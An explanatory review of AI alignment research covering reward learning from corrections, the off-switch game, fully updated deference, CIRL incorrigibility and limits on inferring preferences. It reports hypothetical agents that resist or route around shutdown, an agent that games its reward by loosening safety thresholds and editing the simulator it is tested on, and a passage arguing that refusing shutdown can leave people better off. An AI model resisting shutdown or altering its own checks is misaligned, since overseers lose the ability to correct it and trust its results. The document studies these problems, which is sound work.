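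The robot detects this by estimating β, which here measures how consistent the person's behavior is with the robot's features. Suppose the push leads to a path that scores 4 lower than the robot's own, however it sets its weights. If these are the only two paths, a person with β = 1 would choose the pushed path 1.8% of the time, and a person with β = 0 would choose it half the time. The push therefore favors β = 0 by 28 to one. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and asks to learn a new feature. (A clumsy shove would lower β in the same way, so some of these requests will be false alarms.)

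The person then gives what Bobu and colleagues call feature traces. For each one, she starts with the arm right above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so every pair of points gives a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average length in their reward-learning experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update the weight.

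Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing, and compared it with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. With traces from an expert, their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the network's demonstrations contained more points. They then asked 12 people to teach features in a simulator. The learned features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones, but all 12 people had technical backgrounds and were told which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues did not test whether people can teach a feature they noticed themselves, and they suspect that something as abstract as comfort would be hard to convey.

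In a later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught the robot every feature from scratch before teaching it the reward. This usually outperformed the neural network, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation. The paper also points out that choosing a finite set of features limits the rewards a robot can learn, however powerful the function that combines them. A large neural network that receives only the label "grass", "dirt" or "target" still can't distinguish lava from whatever the classifier mistook it for.

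The main limitation is that Rob's lesson begins with a correction, so somebody has to be watching and intervene before Rob reaches the lava.

### Corrections in words

One verbal correction might cover hazards the robot has not yet encountered. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's list of features after a person comments on its behavior. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for distance from the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics, and drop a feature that no longer seems relevant.

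The researchers tested these edits in small grid worlds, including their own version of LavaLand with a swamp, lava and a harmless meadow. They scored each method from 0 (the worst possible route) to 1 (the best). An earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 when the task required only an addition, but 0.59 when the robot had to widen an existing feature.

Widening is the edit that matters most for unforeseen hazards. It could turn a complaint about the swamp into a feature for dangerous terrain in general, and Rob would avoid lava without a second complaint. The evidence for widening a feature comes from the language model's common sense about what people tend to want, so FLEX in effect replaces one prior with another. The new prior is probably much better for lava than a bell curve centered on zero. But FLEX assumes that objects come with descriptions in words, and a robot that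 perceives lava as dirt would look up the description of dirt.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for noticing which of a robot's existing features people have neglected in their demonstrations. It starts from the observation that people hold steady what they are attending to. If someone keeps a cup level in every demonstration but passes the laptop at varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot compares each feature's variance in the demonstrations with its variance in simulations where a robot did or did not optimize that feature. It then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

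This test would have trouble with lava even if Rob had a feature for it. The lava count is always zero in lava-free demonstrations, so it has no variance. If the robot compared those demonstrations with simulations on maps that contain lava, the zero count would look like careful avoidance, and the robot would not ask about lava. Simulations on lava-free maps would also have a count of zero, so comparing against them would give no evidence about whether lava matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to form a better prior and to choose which pairs of behaviors a person should compare. Both methods assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so neither can ask about a hazard missing from the list.

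### When two sources disagree

A second source of evidence can reveal that something is wrong with the first, but the usual way of combining them can hide the conflict. Suppose Alice's written reward puts lava at −10, and a reward learned from her past behavior puts it at +2. If Rob treats each number as the true value plus random error with a standard deviation of 1, and starts from a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives an average of −4 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Rob is then nearly certain that the true value is close to −4, even though each source's value is more than eight of those standard deviations away.

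Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain that when sources conflict, every candidate reward has a very low likelihood under at least one of them. The product of the likelihoods is then low for every candidate, and rescaling it to add up to one turns the least implausible candidates into confident beliefs. At least one model of how the evidence arose must be wrong, so they want the robot to become less certain.

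Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), mixes behaviors instead of multiplying likelihoods. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of routes, about 30% from a robot following the first reward and the rest from one following the second. It then infers the single reward that best explains the whole set. Repeating this with other proportions produces a distribution of rewards that lead to behavior ranging from the first robot's to the second's. They prove that in the environment used for the simulation, following any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two originals.

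The guarantee has a drawback, which the example of a cooking robot illustrates. Flour can become pasta, or it can become dough and then either cake or avocado toast. One source strongly favors cake, the other strongly favors toast, and both mildly favor pasta. Under MIRD, only cake or toast can turn out to be best, so making dough is sensible, although it rules out pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF lets each source be wrong about each feature separately. This allows for the possibility that both are wrong about their favorite and pasta is best, so the robot should leave the flour alone. The variant is more likely to include the true reward, but it learns less from what the sources agree on.

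*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) takes the more usual approach of treating demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals as evidence about one shared reward. Pooling evidence is efficient when the model of each kind of feedback is roughly right, whereas MIRD is meant for cases where one of those models isn't.

Neither version of MIRD would make Rob wary of lava that both sources had left out. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a robot moving to a new environment needs a distribution that contains the true reward. If the simulated world has no lava, nothing in the inference step would move lava's weight from its default. Every reward in the distribution could then give lava the same value, much as mud stayed at zero for the maximum-entropy learner in Ellis and colleagues' experiments.

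## How much information a safe reward would need: the power-grid agent

Rob went wrong because Alice had left out one or two terrains, and she could have fixed that with one more number. An agent that runs something as complicated as a power grid can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculate how much information a designer would have to give such an agent before it could safely optimize.

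Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity utility. Its reward depends on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Its reward goes up while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Engineers who notice this can rule out both tricks. The three researchers accept that designers can usually patch any failure they have identified, but worry about how many failures a designer would have to foresee.

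An outcome, in this setting, is the whole record of requests, incoming data and logs that the agent will observe. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Such objectives, which the researchers call consequentialist, let an agent find solutions that its designers don't know, including ones they would never have approved.

### An ignorant agent and a misdirected one

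The researchers measure catastrophe against two benchmarks. One is the contemporary value, which is the best average true reward a policy can achieve if it is chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For the grid, this is roughly the value of carrying on as people do now, because an agent that does nothing leaves the grid alone and one that acts at random would be unlikely to get even one code change accepted.

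The primordial value is the best average true reward from an agent that knows its environment perfectly but optimizes a reward unrelated to what anyone wants, such as the output of an untrained neural network. The researchers compare two humanoid robots. One has an untrained controller, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so little that people value is likely to survive.

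True rewards in their model lie between −1 and 1. They consider cases where the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is well above it. They place a safety threshold between the two and call average performance below the threshold catastrophic.

### The bound

Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to reach the safety threshold:

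I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

- I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, in bits. If the designer sends a message of fixed length and the agent builds its proxy from that message, the message must be at least this long.
- p is the attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. The largest such average is p.
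- V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes an unrelated goal. We call V̄ + σ̄/2 the uninformed level.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here they are two biased coins: D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed level of 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. The rest depends on attainability:

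| Attainability | Bound at uninformed level 0.01 | Bound at uninformed level 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 23 bits | 56 bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 5.6 million bits |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 705 gigabytes |

Dividing the uninformed level by 100 multiplies the bound by about 2.4, while dividing attainability by 100 multiplies it by 100. In these examples, the bound becomes enormous because any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable. A person's answer to a two-choice question carries at most one bit, so a company would need at least 2.3 million answers in the middle row, which is expensive but feasible, and at least 2.3 trillion in the bottom row.

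The researchers' estimate for the grid is much larger. They suggest that writing out a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need a list of millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones prove unattainable. I(r*; r̂) would then be millions or billions of terabytes. That seems too high, because the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to write out. If one log in a hundred is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however long the log is. For the divergence to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the uninformed level would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

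### Why the bits add up

The researchers explain the bound with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose each is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and attainable with probability one in a million. The toy case also has a rule linking policies to outcomes, under which a policy chosen blindly is safe more often than an outcome chosen blindly, say 60% of the time. The primordial value is then 0.01 and the contemporary value 0.6, which leaves room for a threshold of 0.5. The argument goes as follows:

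1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, then draw one group at random and make only its outcomes attainable. For the grid, each group might correspond to one combination of weather, demand and equipment failures.
2. The agent knows which group is attainable and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward.
3. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which group will come up. To be safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half of all the groups.
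4. Without any information, the top outcome in a group would be safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits.
5. Rewards are independent, so information about one group is useless for the others. A million groups need at least a million times 2.33 bits.

The designer can't reduce the number of bits needed by concentrating on a few groups. The divergence is convex, so uneven effort with the same average result takes at least as many bits. The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of outcomes instead of groups. No outcome can occur with average probability above p, so roughly the top 1/p outcomes in the ranking have to be good.

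Step 3 also suggests a way to reduce the information needed. If the designer could wait until the attainable group was known, the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.33. Theorem 1 covers only a proxy fixed in advance, and the researchers suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works, from feedback, questions and its surroundings. For the grid, this would help only if an engineer noticed the edited simulator before the blackout.

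### When outcomes resemble each other

Step 5 assumes that feedback on one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. Inverse reward design assumes almost the opposite. A linear reward with three 16-bit weights takes 48 bits and scores every route on every map of grass, dirt and targets. Under Theorem 1, by contrast, any outcome the designer has not described keeps its prior.

Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cluster. A cluster is attainable if the agent can reach at least one outcome in it, so p could be much larger and the bound much smaller.

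The researchers argue that in practice the bound would barely change. If similar outcomes are about equally attainable in any given environment, either the whole cluster is attainable or none of it is. A cluster of a thousand outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, would still be attainable in only one in a million. If their chances were independent instead, at least one of the outcomes would be attainable in about one environment in a thousand, and the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300.

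For the grid, the independent case seems closer to the truth, though even that may be too pessimistic. Two logs that differ only in their timestamps are equally good, but the environment may allow only one of them. People would put both in a cluster such as "the lights stayed on and nobody was hurt". If a capable agent could reach that cluster in 90% of environments, the bound would be 2.6 bits. The bound is only a minimum, so a safe reward could still be hard to write. The bound also depends on the agent already knowing how to sort outcomes the way people do.

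### Where the agent might learn the clusters

The blog essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that a language model can learn this from text. People write constantly about what they value, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns to judge outcomes, with almost no extra work. The essay also argues that judging is generally easier than doing, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. It concedes that a policy could still find flaws in a reward model by optimizing against it directly, which is the situation Theorem 1 describes.

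The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* is more pessimistic. It argues that training favors simple solutions, which helps smart behavior carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behavior. A model could accurately represent the goals its supervisors intend it to have and still pursue different ones.

Experiments on language models give mixed evidence. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) included in a model's training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 evaluations, the model did better than a baseline trained with the same compute. When these conversations covered only health, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. This is hard to reconcile with strict independence, under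 which feedback about medical advice should not have helped outside that subject.

Training carried over less well in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well and another on documents about systems that chose badly, then gave both the same training in reasoning. The two models differed clearly on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The difference mostly disappeared on chat tests, and on agent tests neither model differed significantly on average from one that had not been trained on the documents.

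In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed how the models were meant to behave, then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The documents therefore acted as a prior and determined what the fine-tuning had left open.

None of these experiments had a far more capable agent search for outcomes that the model scores wrongly. They are evidence against strict independence, but they don't show how much independence remains among the unusual outcomes such an agent would find.

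### A moderate amount of optimization

A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing. An agent that chose among them at random would earn the contemporary value. The theorem weights this choice toward the proxy by multiplying each policy's probability by exp(λ × its expected proxy reward), where λ is the optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive λ beat the contemporary value, provided the starting policies are not always equally good.

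Suppose half the policies are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, and the proxy scores them correctly. One policy in a million loosens the safety thresholds and is worth 0, but the proxy scores it at 1.

| Optimization pressure λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.0006 |

The proxy is the same in every row. At low pressure, the bad policy is too rare to matter, and at high pressure the agent chooses almost nothing else. The theorem guarantees that the average rises at first but doesn't locate the turning point. A designer who watched only the proxy reward would see it keep rising past that point. In practice, developers limit the pressure by stopping training early or by keeping the policy close to an earlier one.

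### One wrong number at the junction

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) calculate how accurate a proxy must be to rule out catastrophe. They assume training guarantees that the agent's values match human values exactly, except on a share β of all possible states. The agent then optimizes without limit and ends up in the state it values most. They call a proxy catastrophic if this always drives human value to its minimum.

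In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four but still chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect (worth 1), a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β allows at least one error. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one wrong value could still be enough to make the agent choose a catastrophic one.

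If people do consider some states perfect, the agent must be wrong about all of them and about one other state, provided people assign at least three different values. For example, if letting both trains go straight were worth 1, overrating the crash would only make the two outcomes tie. The proxy would then no longer count as catastrophic, although the agent might still break the tie in favor of the crash.

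Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result for a continuous world, where a catastrophic proxy exists for any error tolerance. They construct one by adding a very thin spike to the value function at the state people like least. A reward that leaves nothing out can also be unsafe. A restaurant agent might correctly value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weigh them differently from its owner and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The kind of error also matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which slightly confusing a means with an end leads to the worst possible result.

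These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues point out that calculating a probability would require a prior over proxies, and the result depends enormously on which prior is chosen. Suppose one of the four railway values, picked at random, is replaced by a random number between 0 and 1. The agent then prefers the crash only if the crash's value is the one replaced and the new number exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%.

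Now suppose there are 20 switches, no setting is worth more than 0.9, and 1% of the values are wrong in the same way. There are about 10,000 errors, and the largest almost certainly exceeds 0.9. The agent chooses that setting, which is effectively random, so the trains crash as often as they would if someone set the switches blindly.

Real training probably doesn't scatter errors like this. Cross and colleagues think a prior that favors simple functions would be natural, but "simple" means having a short description in some programming language, and changing the language can make the probability of any particular proxy arbitrarily large or small.

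### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Cross and colleagues reserve the plain word "catastrophe" for the worst possible result, the one a malicious agent would aim for. In a later paper, Marklund and colleagues objected that the usual concern is an agent that pursues something else and does harm as a by-product. They also dropped their own earlier yardstick, the value of optimizing an unrelated reward, because it depends on what such an agent would achieve, which is far from obvious.

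Their replacement has two reference points. The baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent, so it includes whatever people would go on to achieve by themselves. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a sequence of states that is unrelated to what people want and comes from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can describe. With V∅ for the baseline and V⊥ for the orthogonal value, a performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

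V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

In the grid world, people have already brought things close to a good state and keep improving them. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the starting state and 3.7 the later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that performs at 7.7 has done some harm, perhaps equivalent to knocking over a vase, but is catastrophic only to degree 0.013. An agent that performs at 3.9 has undone half of what people had achieved or would have achieved.

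Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks, to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value deserves the name. A Python program that picks every state of the game's world at random needs only 12 characters, apart from some fixed code, and it produces rubble. They think it very unlikely that any program that short could describe a city worth having, or one that the designer would hate (their example is a city full of spider-shaped buildings for a designer with a phobia of spiders). The result again depends on the programming language, and they admit that in some contrived language the ideal city would have the shortest description.

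Both reference points are averages over a prior, so whether an agent passes depends on whose prior is used. If it were the agent's own, an agent could pass by being optimistic. In the lava bet, a robot that gives unknown ground a 1% chance of being harmful expects to gain 1.9 by crossing, while a designer who puts the chance at 50% expects it to lose 3. Marklund and colleagues therefore average over the designer's uncertainty about preferences she has not yet stated.

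If the prior in Theorem 1 is also the designer's, then the independence assumption means that when the power company's engineers work out how bad a one-hour blackout would be, they learn nothing about how bad a two-hour blackout would be. Hardly any engineer is uncertain in that way, which is probably the best reason to distrust the 290-gigabyte figure.

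## Refusing shutdown after learning everything: the three-utility example

A power company could tolerate a flawed reward function if its engineers could always switch the agent off. An agent that is certain of its objective has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, hoped that uncertainty would remove this reason. If an agent aims to serve people and knows it may have misunderstood them, their attempt to switch it off is evidence about what they want.

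### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this hope as a small game. A robot is considering an action whose value only the human knows. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait, giving her the chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The difference, 4, is the robot's incentive to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

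Human error weakens the robot's incentive to wait. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting if e is below 40%. But a robot that is 99% sure the action is good expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10e from waiting, so it defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer, as when a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool doesn't let the toddler switch it off.

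When the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if a random event such as lightning, rather than a person, operated the switch. Deference therefore requires both an uncertain robot and a human whose choices track what is good for her. Designers can't simply add uncertainty, because a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants is also less useful, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

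In this game, the robot can learn the action's value only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn the value, and then choose. If the 60:40 robot could learn the value elsewhere at a loss of 0.1 utility, it would expect 5.9 from doing so, against 5.5 from waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the agent can get its information and how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

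### Six options for a paperclip maker

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an undated article that describes the state of research as of 2017, bases its objection on this loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that attributes the article to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restates the objection with an example about office supplies.

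An agent has three hypotheses about what humans want, each with probability 1/3: blue paperclips (U₁), red paperclips (U₂) and yellow staples (U₃). All three are wrong, because humans want something else, V. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The agent then rules out U₁ and assigns probability 1/2 to each of U₂ and U₃.

Arbital states the agent's choice as an inequality. To put numbers on it, suppose a perfect result under the correct function is worth 100, a result aimed at the wrong one is worth 0, and an even mixture is worth 50. The agent believes humans left to themselves would achieve 60 under whichever function is correct. Learning which function that is would lower the agent's result by 5.

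| Option | Value the agent expects | Value to humans under V |
|---|---|---|
| Keep making blue paperclips | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to red paperclips | 50 | 0 |
| Switch to yellow staples | 50 | 0 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 0 |
| Shut down and leave it to humans | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then make it | 95 | 0 |

Without the last option, the agent would shut down, even though it thinks it would be better than humans at getting what they want if it knew what that was. More hypotheses make shutdown more attractive. If 1,000 equally likely utility functions remained, a mixture would be worth 0.1, and the agent would only need to expect humans to do better than that to prefer shutting down.

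The learning option removes this advantage, because its value depends on what the agent will know later. It beats shutdown even if the agent expects to identify the right function only two times in three. If the agent can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act alone, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

One possible repair is to make the agent believe that it can't learn from people's behavior which utility function is correct. Arbital argues that this would also remove the reason to shut down. Shutdown was attractive because the agent expected humans to behave differently depending on which function was correct, which meant it could learn from watching them. If their behavior contained no clue, the agent's own compromise between the functions would probably be at least as good as theirs. When nothing can resolve an agent's uncertainty, it maximizes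 the average of its utility functions, like a robot planning with the average lava weight. It would defend that average as it would any fixed goal, and resist programmers who tried to change its prior.

### The hypothesis with probability zero

The agent can never discover V, because its prior gave V probability zero. If the programmers protest against red paperclips too, the agent becomes nearly certain that they want staples. If they then protest against staples, it must attribute the protest to human error. Even a tiny positive probability would have let the agent discover V. Suppose V had started at one in a million, and each protest was ten times as likely under V as under any rival. Six protests would bring V to about even odds, and 12 would bring the odds to about a million to one in its favor.

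Suppose V had replaced yellow staples on the original list. By avoiding shutdown, the agent would discover V and deliver 95, while humans alone would manage 60. Its refusal would leave people better off, so refusing shutdown does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

Defenders of the approach therefore argue that fully updated deference combines two other problems, a misspecified prior and the effort required to keep beliefs accurate. A system can be very effective and still be wrong about the world, and competition may reward developers more for effective action than for calibrated beliefs. Both problems are serious, but agents with fixed goals have them too.

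Russell made a similar objection in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the agent could become certain of such a bad utility function only if its prior had ruled out everything except paperclips. He would even accept a prior that excluded the true utility function, as long as it included a close substitute. If maximizing the substitute gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than they would be through their own efforts.

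Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that any learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from human values. The agent stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but if the programmers had left out one line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

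According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. That depends partly on what counts as a close substitute. Russell's 99.9% refers to the value people end up with, a much stricter test than agreement on 99.9% of outcomes. At Cross and colleagues' railway junction, a single wrong value was enough to cause a crash.

Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the agent should ask permission first. That is a good answer when the agent has some hypothesis under which continuing is harmful. The agent in the table has no such hypothesis. It expects to do better by running under both the red-paperclip and yellow-staple hypotheses, so it has nothing to gain from asking.

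### One wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show that programmers can build such an agent without believing that paperclips are valuable. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a robot works for a human whose reward function it has to infer.

Carey's robot can take a certain reward of 1 or an option worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and advises the robot. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have written 2 + 52θ by mistake. A faulty robot believes the second option is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever the human says. One time in 20, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average result, which outweighs the gains from all the other cases.

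Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe option and then a shutdown, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty one will take it. The programmers could also reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down. A reward that exactly replaces what the robot would lose works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly better off.

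Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. If the formula is right but the robot assigns zero probability to θ = 1, it values the risky option at 2 and treats every warning as a mistake. In Carey's games, the human chooses at random less than 1% of the time. At a rate of 1%, a warning is 199 times as likely when θ is 1 as when θ is 0, so a prior of one in 10,000 would be just enough to make the robot heed the warning.

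One proposed safeguard has the robot follow orders for a trial period, then act independently only if its model predicted those orders accurately. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad. Because they look the same to the robot, it predicts the human's choice perfectly, passes the test, and from then on always performs the bad one. A robot that scores lava as dirt fails in the same way.

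Carey would rather rely on a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Engineers could verify its code even if the prior and the reward function were full of errors. The rest of the system would still have to lack any incentive to remove the module, and the games illustrate how difficult that is. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a different approach by Nayebi (2025), which ranks the agent's objectives in strict order and keeps the agent open to correction without any uncertainty about preferences.

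### A prior that leaves nothing out

If the problem is a zero in the prior, an obvious fix is a prior without zeros. A universal simplicity prior covers every program that computes a utility function and halves the probability for each additional bit of program length, so any computable V has a positive probability. If V takes 1,000 more bits to write than "red paperclips", it starts at odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one against relative to "red paperclips", but 1,000 independent observations that are each twice as likely under V would make the two equally probable.

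Carey considers exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values intractable, so programmers have to approximate it, and every shortcut gives them another chance to make a mistake. Large sets of hypotheses are manageable in some settings. The Oversight Game mentions a Minecraft assistant that handles more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but even a set that large can leave out the goal that matters.

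The fix also removes much of the reason for wanting a deferential agent. Many researchers doubted that anyone could write the right prior, so they wanted an agent that would accept shutdown. If the agent accepts correction only when its learning procedure would reach the right answer from unlimited data, someone has to find such a procedure first.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolates this task in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The agent has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. Predicting her perfectly would only let the agent imitate her. To do better, it needs to know which of her actions are mistakes, and he expects a model of those mistakes to be as hard to write as a complete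 model of her behavior. A crude model is good enough for driving, but probably not for designing a city.

### Five explanations of one alarm clock

A universal prior would have to cover those mistakes too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can't identify them. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

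Suppose Alice sets her alarm for six every night and stays in bed until seven every morning. At least five pairs explain this:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Sensible, but weak-willed at six in the morning | Early exercise is good | Help her get up |
| Indifferent | Produces this behavior whatever the reward | Everything is worth 0 | Anything at all |
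| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the rest | Keep her routine as it is |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the rest | Break up her routine |
| Reversed | The intended planner, applied to the reward with its sign flipped | Early exercise is bad | Keep her in bed |

All five predict the same behavior in every situation, so their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior. In the lava example, Alice could at least have added a map that contained lava, but here even a complete record of what she would do in every situation would leave those probabilities unchanged. Without assumptions about the planner, every policy the agent could follow has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward that fits the behavior.

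A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. Someone could add a bonus for entering each state and charge it back on leaving. If h(s) is the bonus for state s and γ is the rate at which future rewards lose value, the new reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behavior can't distinguish r′ from r, however rich the data, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same family of rewards for the choice models that economists use. Confusing r′ with r does no harm in an unchanged environment, whereas confusing the intended pair with the reversed one would make the agent work against Alice.

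Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every pair that fits can generate Alice's policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few extra instructions to build the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, so all three are among the simplest that fit.
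3. The reversed pair adds two minus signs to the intended one, so those two are about equally simple.

Pairs that are "about equally simple" can still differ greatly in probability. If the minus signs take 20 bits, a prior that halves with every bit makes the reversed pair about a million times less likely than the intended one. A bigger problem is that the intended pair may be much longer than the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy ones. A gap of 1,000 bits would put the odds against it at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, and this time no observation of her behavior could improve them.

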